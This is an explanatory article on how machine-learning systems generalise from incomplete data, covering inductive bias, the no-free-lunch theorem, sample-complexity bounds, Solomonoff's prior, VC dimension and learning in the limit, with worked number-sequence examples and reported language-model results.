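# Inductive inference from incomplete data in machine learning: how systems generalise from few examples, and when they extrapolate with unwarranted confidence

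## What a learning system does with incomplete data

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general rule that covers both. Machine learning automates this process. A program takes in examples, adjusts itself until it reproduces them, and then answers questions about new cases. The examples are nearly always incomplete data, meaning they don't determine what the program has to predict, either because values are missing or because nobody observed most of the cases. The program must therefore rely on something besides the data to make its predictions, as a short number sequence shows.

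Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, on the rule that the nth term is 2^n. But the rule n² − n + 2 also fits all three numbers exactly, and its fourth term is 14. The tenth term is 1,024 under the first rule and 92 under the second.

The rival rule comes from geometry. Its values, listed in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as *A386480*, are the largest numbers of regions that n circles can cut the plane into. The maximum requires every pair of circles to cross at two points and no three to pass through the same point. Weisstein's *Plane Division by Circles* explains that the nth circle then adds 2(n − 1) regions, so the fourth adds six to the existing eight. Anyone who counted the regions for one, two and three circles and inferred doubling would be wrong at the fourth. Longer runs can also mislead. Harvey Mudd College's *Misleading Sequence* counts the regions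 of a disk after straight lines have joined every pair of n points on its edge. The first five counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the correct formula gives 31 for the sixth.

Each of these rules is a hypothesis, a candidate account of what the unobserved cases are like. The set of hypotheses that a learner is able to consider is its hypothesis space. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. A learner whose hypothesis space holds only curves of the form a + bn + cn² has no choice to make about 2, 4, 8, since exactly one such curve passes through three points, and it answers 14. A learner that can only multiply by a constant answers 16, also with no rival in view. Widen the first space to cubic curves and any fourth term at all becomes possible, because

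n² − n + 2 + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

reproduces 2, 4, 8 for every value of k. The added product is zero at the three known positions and adds 6k at the fourth. With k = 1/3 the fourth term is 16, just as in doubling, and the fifth is 30.

A learner's confidence in an answer can come entirely from its bias. Suppose a learner starts out 99 per cent sure of doubling and 1 per cent sure of the circle rule. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Both hypotheses predict 2, 4, 8 with certainty, so the ratio is one and the odds stay at 99 to 1. The data would have eliminated the rule 2n, which gives 2, 4, 6, but they don't favour doubling over the circle rule. The learner is therefore 99 per cent confident in the answer 16 only because it started out 99 per cent sure of doubling.

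How much this matters depends on where the prediction falls. The training range is the region of inputs that the training data cover, here n = 1 to n = 3. Prediction inside it is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. Drawn as continuous curves, the two rules differ by less than 0.1 throughout the range (at n = 2.5 they are about 5.66 and 5.75), but at n = 10 one is about eleven times the other. Interpolation is usually safer for this reason, though it also depends on an assumption. Adding 100·sin(πn) to either rule gives a curve that still passes through all three known points but is 100 higher at n = 2.5. A learner that ignores such curves has a bias towards smooth ones.

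### Three kinds of gap

Practical systems meet gaps of three kinds, and each calls for a different assumption.

One kind of incomplete data is a record with a missing value. A clinic keeps a table of patients' ages, weights and blood pressures, and one patient has no blood pressure reading. A program can estimate it from patients of similar age and weight. The estimate is sound only if, among such patients, whether a reading is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. If nurses tend to skip the measurement for patients who look well, the estimates will be too high.

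Training data can also be incomplete because it lacks new cases of a familiar kind. A spam filter was not trained on the exact email that will arrive tomorrow, but it was trained on many similar ones. Its use rests on the assumption that tomorrow's mail comes from the same mixture as the training data, which stops being true when spammers change their wording. Any such difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

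Some cases fall outside the training range. Suppose a house-price model trained on sales of flats between 30 and 150 square metres is used to price a villa of 600 square metres. It returns a price in the same format as any other, but the figure depends on how the fitted curve happens to continue beyond the training data. The edge of the training range is also hard to see when there are many inputs. The training data may include large flats and flats in cheap districts, but no large flats in cheap districts. For such a flat, each input looks ordinary even though the combination is new.

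### The generate-and-check loop

A person working on the circle problem with some care would go through a cycle of proposing a hypothesis, testing it, and keeping, revising or dropping it:

1. Propose a hypothesis: each new circle doubles the number of regions.
2. Derive its consequences: one, two, three and four circles should give 2, 4, 8 and 16.
3. Compare these with the known facts: the first three counts match.
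4. Seek new facts: draw a fourth circle and count.
5. Revise: the count is 14 at most, so doubling goes, and a rule that adds 2(n − 1) each time takes its place.

The choice between the rules depends on step four here, and a badly chosen fact helps little. Recounting the regions of two circles would have given a result that fits both rules. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a real example from genetics in *HypoSpace*. They listed every logical rule consistent with records of whether yeast survived when experimenters had disabled one or two of six related genes. The list shrank as they added results for pairs, and it shrank most when they added a pair whose joint loss is lethal.

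Ordinary training of a machine-learning system follows most of the cycle. It starts with a proposal, which is some setting of the system's adjustable numbers. It computes the outputs that setting gives for the training examples, measures the error against the known answers, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats these steps, often millions of times. It has no counterpart to step four, because training fits the data it has and includes no search for a fact that would refute the fit. Given 2, 4, 8, it can stop at either rule, since both have zero error.

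Developers usually check a system by holding back part of the data and testing the finished system on it. This catches a system that has merely memorised its examples, but the held-back cases normally come from the same collection as the rest, so they cannot expose a rule that fails only outside the training range. In active learning, the program requests new facts by picking the cases that people should label next, commonly those it is least certain about. This is only limited help with the 99 per cent learner above, because it is sure about the cases it gets wrong. People also neglect step four, a tendency studied with the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task.

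A more orderly search would still need a bias. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot describes learning by enumeration: list the possible rules in order of simplicity, take the first one that agrees with the data, and use it to predict the next item. For streams of zeros and ones drawn from a countable family of possibilities (one that fits in a numbered list), the method always works if one ignores how much computation it needs. Belot argues that it becomes severely limiting once computation is taken into account. Even with unlimited computation, somebody has to choose the order. A list that starts with the shortest formulas reaches 2^n before n² − n + 2, while one that starts with the polynomials of lowest degree reaches n² − n + 2 first, since 2^n is not a polynomial.

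### Hume and Goodman

The philosopher David Hume raised this difficulty in 1739, when he asked what reasoning leads from observed cases to unobserved ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* uses the example of people who expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because all bread so far has. This inference seems to need the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot prove the principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot support it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it. Hume concluded that custom or habit, not reason, drives such inferences. He did not dispute that people make them, or that they tend to succeed.

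Even a learner that trusts the past must decide which past pattern to continue, a further problem that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in the twentieth century. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman argued that people favour "green" because it is more entrenched, meaning that they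 have used it in far more past generalisations than "grue". This describes a bias but does not derive it from the data.

A learning system fails if it starts as a blank slate. Shalizi, in *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999), counts this among the field's fairly strong results, and says that a machine, a baby or a scientist needs some hints, or a restricted set of hypotheses, to make progress. The no-free-lunch theorem is a related mathematical result.

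### Neural networks, language models and calibration

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The network's hypothesis space is the set of functions it can produce with different weights. In a large network, many of those functions fit the same training data, and which one the network learns depends on the layout of its layers, its starting weights and the method used to adjust them. These are all part of the inductive bias, although nobody stated them as preferences for one rule over another.

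A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Text, like a number sequence, can fit more than one rule. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out that if two tokens always occur together in the same order, the data cannot show whether one or both matter for what follows. The same paper argues that features of the architecture, such as the changing number of units from layer to layer, bias the network towards simple models. After the initial training, developers refine the model for particular tasks in a stage called post-training. Improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report.

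A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. In those steps it can carry out part of the generate-and-check loop by proposing a rule, working out what the rule implies, comparing that with the facts in the prompt, and trying another. But it cannot count the regions of a fourth drawing unless somebody supplies the drawing or a tool that fetches it.

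Writing out reasoning steps does help. In one task from Chen and colleagues, a model is told which parts of a small hidden network respond when each part is disturbed, and must propose every causal diagram that fits. With six parts, GPT-5 recovered 99.2 per cent of the valid diagrams, while GPT-4o, which does not write out such steps by default, recovered 6.7 per cent. When the researchers enlarged the problem to 160 valid diagrams, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still proposed only valid ones, but recovered 71, 72 and 58 per cent of them. If the models had 160 attempts, in line with the study's usual budget of one per valid diagram, picking valid diagrams uniformly at random would recover about 63 per cent by the paper's formula. The models should have done much better than that, because they were given their earlier proposals.

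A second task in the same study shows the bias more directly. The models had to propose logical rules linking the traits of two parents to a trait of their offspring. In one comparison, GPT-5 found 61 per cent of the valid rules with up to three logical operators, but none of the seven models found any valid rule with more than three. When asked for rules of a stated complexity, Grok 4 found 17 per cent of the complex ones and Gemini 2.5 Pro still found none. A preference for simple rules is often useful, but here the complex rules fitted the data just as well.

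A learner's confidence can be trusted to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the learner is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance. Calibration therefore depends on the cases as well as the learner. If 99 in every 100 sequences that begin 2, 4, 8 continue by doubling, a learner that is 99 per cent confident in doubling is perfectly calibrated on them. If it is given only counts of circles, which do not continue by doubling, it is wrong every time. Abstention, which means declining to answer when confidence is too low, would not prevent these errors, because the learner's confidence stays at 99 per cent.

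In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave ambiguous number sequences to three OpenAI models, all now superseded. They asked for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule, then checked whether the rule produced the number. The two matched in 67 per cent of cases for the weakest model, text-davinci-003, and 82 per cent for GPT-4, compared with roughly 9 and 15 per cent if the choices had been independent. The models had mostly settled on one reading, but their assessments of their own consistency were poor. The two weaker models tended to call their answers consistent when they were not, and GPT-4 underrated its consistency. For text-davinci-003, the researchers could also see the probabilities behind the answers. The model almost always gave substantial probability to other correct continuations, so a user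 who saw only its single answer would not have known there was a close rival.

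## Theory: what a finite set of examples can settle

Without an inductive bias, a learner has no basis in its data for favouring one answer over another about cases it hasn't seen. In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published separate versions of the no-free-lunch theorem, which makes this precise with a counting argument.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl will taste good from whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. These three yes/no inputs give eight possible bowls. Suppose she has tried five and disliked them all. Each of the remaining three could be good or bad, so there are eight possible ways to label them. Any prediction she makes about a bowl is wrong in half of those eight cases, so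 her predictions for the three bowls average 1.5 mistakes. Predicting "bad" for all three therefore does no better on average than predicting "good" for all three or any mixture of the two.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a general form of the no-free-lunch result in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every labelling of the cases is equally likely, every learner has an expected error rate of (|Y| − 1)/|Y| on unseen cases, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. The rate is one half with two labels and nine tenths with the ten digits. The result also applies to methods for choosing between learners. Cross-validation selects the learner that scores best on held-back data, but averaged over all labellings, it does no better on unseen cases than a method that selects the worst.

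### Are all completions equally likely?

The theorem's weak point is that it averages over all completions as if they were equally likely, which assumes from the start that the five bad bowls of oatmeal carry no information about the sixth. Four of the eight completions make the sixth bowl good and four make it bad, so its chance of being good is one half, as it was before anyone tasted anything. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, on the same assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

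The obvious reply is that real-world labels are not random, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence for this. Random data rarely compress by much. If all bit strings of some length are equally likely, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string can print it is at most one in 524,288. The researchers trained neural networks on standard image and tabular datasets, then used the networks' predictions to encode the correct labels in fewer bits. Even counting the bits needed to store the network, most of the label sets shrank well below their original size, so those labels were not random draws. But people tend to assemble datasets where they expect to find a pattern, which biases the sample towards labels that compress. And a pattern in past labels is evidence about future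 ones only if we already trust induction, which is the problem Hume raised.

Wolpert's claim concerned what anyone can prove about learners without assumptions about the world. He did not claim that learners do equally well in practice, and he put the burden on users to show that the real distribution of problems suits their algorithm. He argued that for every distribution that favours one learner, another distribution favours its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the equal weighting from problems to distributions over problems, and that Wolpert must justify it there too.

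A weaker claim needs no weighting. For any fixed rule that turns data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. The oatmeal eater who always predicts "bad" fails if the last three bowls are good, while someone who predicts "good" for them succeeds. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, a sum that measures roughly how well the learner's guesses match the targets that actually occur. A learner therefore needs a bias that suits its problems, but the theorem doesn't show how to find one.

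### How many examples are enough

Once somebody has chosen a bias, theory can say a good deal more. Take cases described by 20 yes/no features, and let the hypothesis space contain only rules that require certain features to be present, such as "feature 2 and feature 5". Each feature is either required or ignored, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 rules. The learner picks any rule that makes no mistakes on its training examples. That rule will probably do well on new cases if

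m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

m is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. The user chooses ε, the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ, the acceptable risk of drawing a sample that fails to rule out some hypothesis with a higher error rate.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the idea behind the proof. Call a rule bad if its true error rate is above ε. A bad rule is wrong on a random example with probability at least ε, so it is right on all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them is right on all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to δ or less and solving for m gives the bound.

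With 2^20 rules, a permitted error of 5 per cent and 95 per cent assurance, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 337.2, so 338 examples are enough. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of examples needed, to 675.

If the learner drops its bias and considers every possible labelling of the cases, |H| becomes 2 to the power 1,048,576. The bound then requires about 14.5 million examples, although only about a million distinct cases exist. This agrees with the no-free-lunch theorem, since an unbiased learner gets no useful guarantee about cases it hasn't seen.

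Often no rule fits the sample perfectly. A related bound, used by Goldblum and colleagues, limits how far a rule's true error can exceed its error on the sample. Keeping that gap to 5 percentage points with 2^20 rules takes 3,372 examples, ten times as many as when a rule fits perfectly. The same formula is good news for developers who compare many models on held-back data. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of choosing the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back cases. They put the gap between the chosen model's error on those cases and its true error at under 3.4 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, though their printed formula gives a tighter 2.4.

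All of these figures require the test cases to come from the same distribution as the training cases. The MIT slides call this an assumption of "uniformity of nature", and it serves the same purpose as the principle that Hume could not justify. Suppose 4 per cent of training cases are of a rare kind, and a rule gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 4 per cent, within the limit. If the rare kind makes up 60 per cent of the cases in use, the error rate rises to 60 per cent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover that mixture. The bound also sets no limit on errors for inputs that never occur in the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee about extrapolation.

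The 95 per cent describes the procedure before the sample is drawn, and means that at least 95 per cent of possible samples would eliminate every bad rule. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg warns in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that it is easy to misread this figure as the probability that a rule learned from one particular sample is good. If all 338 examples are copies of the same case, the guarantee still holds, but nobody should trust the rule learned from them. The bound also doesn't guarantee finding the true rule. That is the aim of identification in the limit, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002).

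### The number game and the size principle

People often manage with far fewer examples than such bounds require. The MIT slides compare a bound of more than 200 examples, for 95 per cent confidence that the error is below 10 per cent, with the five to seven that were enough in the psychologist Jerome Bruner's experiments on concept learning. The numbers differ partly because the bound has to hold in the worst case. The bound also takes into account only whether each hypothesis fits the data, while a Bayesian learner also considers how probable each hypothesis made the data.

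The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a number game. The player sees a few numbers drawn at random from a hidden set of whole numbers from 1 to 100, and must judge which other numbers belong to the set. Suppose the first example is 16. If the set is "even numbers up to 100", which has 50 members, the probability of drawing 16 is 1/50. If it is "powers of two up to 100", which has six members (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), the probability is 1/6. By Bayes's rule, this single example favours the smaller set by 50/6, or about 8.3 to 1. Four examples, 16, 8, 2 and 64, favour it by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1, because four random draws from the even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two. The size principle is that, among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones are favoured, and their advantage multiplies with each example.

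These ratios leave out priors, the probabilities the learner gave the hypotheses at the start. A learner who thought even numbers ten times as likely would still slightly favour even numbers after seeing 16, but would favour powers of two by about 480 to 1 after all four numbers. The learner predicts by averaging over the remaining hypotheses. If these two are the only hypotheses and have equal priors, the chance that 10 belongs is about 11 per cent after one example and 0.02 per cent after four.

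Tenenbaum's participants showed a similar change. After seeing only 16, they spread their judgements over many numbers, including other powers of two, other even numbers and numbers close to 16. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the remaining powers of two and little else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they favoured numbers near 20. Neither choosing the smallest concept that fits the examples nor choosing the simplest would produce this pattern. According to the MIT slides, which contrast these two policies, people usually settle somewhere between them, particularly after one example. Averaging over hypotheses also gives intermediate answers. However, the modeller chooses the hypotheses and their priors, so a good match with people is weaker evidence for the theory than it would be if the theory fixed them.

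The priors are needed too. The set containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64 has four members, so the size principle favours it over the powers of two by (6/4)^4, or about 5 to 1. A learner that predicts 4 and 32 must have given that set a much lower prior than the powers of two.

The 4,800 to 1 ratio also assumes that the examples were drawn from the concept. If somebody instead picked four numbers without regard to the concept and then reported that all four belonged to it, the reports would favour neither hypothesis, just as 2, 4, 8 favoured neither doubling nor the circle rule. A learner that wrongly assumes the numbers were drawn from the concept will be almost certain of powers of two, despite having no evidence for them over even numbers.

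### Solomonoff's preference for short programs

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to serve for every problem. Each hypothesis is a computer program, written in bits, that prints data. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves it. The prior weight of a string x is the total for all programs p whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

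To predict the next bit, the learner compares M for x followed by 1 with M for x followed by 0. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the shortest remaining programs get the most weight. A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. Lattimore and Hutter contrast a string of a million ones, which has a very short description, with a record of a million coin tosses, which would probably need about a million bits.

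Nobody can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever print x. No general method can always distinguish programs that run for ever without printing x from those that are merely slow. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate towards the true value, but never shows how large the remaining error is. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that standard compression software could provide a usable approximation.

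The prior also depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, however long the data are. The constant hardly matters when the data are long, but it can determine the result when they are short, since a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100, about 10^30. Lattimore and Hutter accept that the effect can be fairly large in a problem with 16 cases, but expect it to disappear above about 1,000 cases for natural choices of language.

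The simplest continuation of 2, 4, 8 depends on the language used to describe the sequence. To measure how complex a sequence is, Goldblum and colleagues use a small language with addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i, which counts from 0. In that language the circle rule is i × i + i + 2, which takes three operations. Doubling can't be written, because no fixed combination of those operations grows as fast as 2^i. If the language also has a symbol for powers, doubling can be written as 2 × 2^i, which takes only two operations, so the simplest continuation changes from 14 to 16.

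The no-free-lunch theorem fails under Solomonoff's prior. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner then beats guessing on average, though they call this result extremely weak. They prove a stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its data, provided the training cases are well spread, as a random selection would be. They show why this condition matters with the 16 strings of four bits, each labelled with its first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0, so the simplest rule is likely to be "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses select the training cases, the learner will very probably find the right rule.

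### Does simplicity track truth?

Solomonoff's prior is a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit. Anselm Blumer and colleagues defended the advice in 1987 by arguing that short rules that fit many examples are probably accurate. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) bit strings of length n or less, so only a limited number of rules have short descriptions. By the sample bound, a rule chosen from a small set is probably accurate if it fits many examples.

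However, the bound depends on the number of hypotheses, not on what they are like. With 2^20 rules that each take pages to write down, 338 examples are still enough, provided the list is fixed before looking at the data. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, as Sterkenburg's 2023 paper recounts, and Daniel Herrmann later built an "anti-Occam" algorithm that chooses from small sets of complicated rules and has a parallel guarantee. The argument supports fixing a short list in advance, but it gives no reason to think that simple rules are true more often. Which rules count as simple also depends on the language used to write them.

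Sterkenburg's reply measures the simplicity of whole sets of hypotheses instead of single ones. The VC dimension of a set of yes/no rules, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above c" can label one point either way, but with two points they can't label the lower one yes and the higher one no, so their VC dimension is 1. Rewriting the rules in another notation doesn't change this number. It doesn't always match intuition. Rules made from the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but they can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every way, so their VC dimension is infinite. A central theorem is that a large enough sample makes training error a reliable guide to true error, for every rule in the set and whatever the distribution, if and only if the VC dimension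 is finite.

This supports a preference for simple sets as a means to an end, since the guarantee requires the restriction. A second paper titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) extends the argument to regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity to the training error. The set of all polynomials has an infinite VC dimension, but a learner can still get a guarantee if it divides them into smaller sets, by degree for example, and picks the curve with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the curve's set.

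The reply works, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Blumer and colleagues wanted. It doesn't imply that the truth is simple, and the guarantee takes the division into sets as given. As Sterkenburg says, theory can't show that dividing polynomials by degree is the right choice. A learner that tries straight lines first has a tighter guarantee if the best rule is a straight line and a looser one otherwise.

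Goldblum and colleagues defend simplicity on empirical grounds instead. They generated number sequences in their small language and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the sequences became more complex, and the largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did. Untrained networks with random weights also tended to produce repetitive strings, so the bias comes partly from the architecture. If most real data are simple in a similar sense, this bias would help explain why networks generalise at all. But that assumption is about the data people have met so far, and it could hold for most problems and still fail for the one at hand.

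### Applying the theorems to trained networks

Counting hypotheses gives no useful bound for most neural networks. A network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and the sample bound requires about 222 million examples to reach 5 per cent error with 95 per cent assurance. Yet developers often get good results from networks that have more weights than training examples. Counting what a network could learn can't explain this. Researchers have also trained image networks to reproduce randomly assigned labels, which leave nothing to generalise, and a bound based only on the network's flexibility has to allow for that outcome.

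Better bounds look at the network that training actually produced. If K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a language fixed beforehand, and n is the number of examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a network that compresses to 2,000 bits and learned from 50,000 examples, the added term is about 12 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. It no longer depends on the number of weights. Goldblum and colleagues applied a bound of this type to small networks designed for photographs but trained on tabular data. They turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column. The bounds came close to the error rates measured on test data. Such theorems can therefore limit the error of a particular trained network, provided that it compresses well and that its future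 inputs resemble its past ones.

Compression-based generalisation bounds certify an average error rate over the training distribution. A network with a guaranteed error rate of 5 per cent may be wrong on one in twenty cases of every type, or on every case of one uncommon type, and the guarantee doesn't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't show whether the network's stated confidence falls on the cases it gets wrong, so calibration has to be measured separately. Two networks that fit the training data equally well and compress to the same size get the same guarantee, even if they disagree about every input outside the training range. Finding out which is right on those inputs requires experiments.

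## Theory: when checking a hypothesis is harder than producing it

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Suppose someone wants to choose, from a list of 50 large numbers, some that add up to an exact target. There are 2^50 possible selections, about 1.1 million billion, and in the worst case the work required by every known method grows exponentially with the length of the list. But checking a proposed selection takes at most 49 additions. A correct selection is called a certificate, a short piece of evidence that shows the target can be reached.

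NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

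This advantage applies only to a "yes". If no selection reaches the target, showing this may require ruling out all 2^50 selections, because no known kind of short certificate exists for every such list. Like "no selection works", a scientific hypothesis is usually a claim about every case, but its cases are unlimited.

### Claims about every case

"All copper expands when heated" covers pieces that nobody has mined yet, so no finite list of pieces that expanded would prove it, but one piece that shrank would refute it. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. The asymmetry is reversed for "some other planet has life", since one discovery would prove it but no finite search of an endless universe could refute it. "Every star has a planet" is hard both to prove and to refute, because there are always more stars to examine, and a star with no visible planet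 may have one that is too small to see.

Mathematical claims can avoid this problem. The rule that the nth circle adds 2(n − 1) regions covers infinitely many drawings, and a proof of a few lines is a certificate for all of them. A general claim about copper has no such certificate, because its proof would need a premise about unobserved copper, and justifying that premise raises Hume's problem again.

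Refuting a hypothesis can also be hard, because someone first has to work out what it implies. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but its consequences can be difficult to calculate. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut used it to calculate the rate at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns, and got about half the observed value. He proposed adding a term to the law, which took little effort, but it took him until 1749 to find that his calculation had left out quantities that mattered and that the original law gave roughly the right rate. Checking many hypotheses multiplies this work, since comparing 1,000 hypotheses with 100 known facts takes up to 100,000 derivations.

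Even a correctly derived prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as the hypothesis. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Taken at face value, this refuted a central claim of relativity. But the prediction also assumed that the timing equipment worked, and the team later traced the result mainly to a badly connected optical fibre.

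The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can never test a hypothesis in isolation, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to the whole of knowledge. If a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together imply an observation, and the observation fails, it follows only that H and A are not both true. How much the failure should lower confidence in each depends on how credible each was beforehand. Suppose a researcher gives H a probability of 90 per cent and A 60 per cent, treats them as independent, and would expect the observation half the time if either or both were false. After the failure, Bayes's rule lowers the probability of H to 78 per cent and that of A to 13 per cent. If she had started with 60 per cent for H and 90 per cent for A, the same evidence would have lowered H to 13 per cent.

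### Identifying a rule from its examples

Learning theory has a precise version of the problem with universal claims. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) starts from a game between a learner and an adversary that Mark Gold described in 1967. Both players know a list of candidate sets, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats if it likes, but every member must appear eventually. After each example, the learner names a candidate. The learner sees only positive examples and is never told whether its guesses are right. It achieves identification in the limit if, after finitely many examples, it names the correct set and keeps naming it from then on.

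A learner can settle on the right answer without ever being able to confirm it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates, the set of all strings of letters and the set of strings with an even number of letters. The learner guesses "even" until a string with an odd number of letters appears, then switches permanently to "all strings". This strategy always ends on the right answer. But if the right answer is "even", no finite number of examples can prove it, because a string with an odd number of letters could still appear if the answer were "all strings".

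Some infinite lists are just as manageable. Suppose the candidates are the positive multiples of 1, the positive multiples of 2, and so on. After seeing 12, 18 and 30, the learner guesses "multiples of 6", because 6 is the greatest common divisor of the data. New examples can lower that divisor but never raise it, so it can change only finitely many times, and it stops at the correct value.

The half-lines {−n, −n + 1, −n + 2, …} for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on are easy to identify, since the learner can guess the half-line that begins at the lowest number seen so far. Adding just one more candidate, the set of all integers, makes identification impossible. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a slightly larger version of this collection.

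The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upwards. At some point the learner must guess "the half-line from 0", because the adversary could continue this way forever and that would be the right set. When it does, the adversary reveals −1 and continues upwards from where it left off. The learner must eventually switch to "the half-line from −1", and the adversary then reveals −2. If this never stops, every integer appears, so the hidden set is the set of all integers and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often. A learner that avoids this by staying with "all integers" fails whenever the hidden set is a half-line.

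In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections a learner can identify. Each candidate L must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its members that does not fit inside any candidate that is a proper subset of L. The number −3 alone is a tell-tale for the half-line from −3, because every other candidate that contains −3 also contains −4, which is outside that half-line. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers fits inside some half-line. Every finite collection meets Angluin's condition, but many standard infinite ones do not.

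The difficulty comes from hypotheses that are too broad. A hypothesis that contains the whole hidden set and more agrees with every positive example, whereas one that leaves out a member of the set fails when that member appears.

### Producing examples without knowing the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task from identifying the hidden set to naming a new member of it after each example. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it names belongs to the set and has not already appeared in the data. They prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite sets.

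This is trivial with the half-lines, because the learner can name an integer larger than any it has seen, and that integer belongs to every candidate. The learner never makes an error, even though it learns nothing about where the hidden set begins.

Other collections have no such safe answer. In one of their examples, the hidden set is an infinite arithmetic progression together with a finite set of unrelated numbers. Every number seen so far might be one of the unrelated ones, so no new number is certain to be in the hidden set. The learner can still guess by adding the difference between the two largest numbers seen so far to the larger one. For example, if the set is 5, 15, 25 and so on, together with 2, 8 and 77, and the two largest numbers seen are 85 and 105, the learner correctly names 125. Once the data include all the unrelated numbers and two larger members of the progression,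 the learner makes no more errors, but it cannot tell when this has happened.

After t examples, the general algorithm searches the first t candidates on the list for critical ones, which fit the data and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits. It takes the last critical candidate and names an unseen member of it. Taking the first candidate that fits the data would fail, because that candidate could be too broad, and no later example would rule it out.

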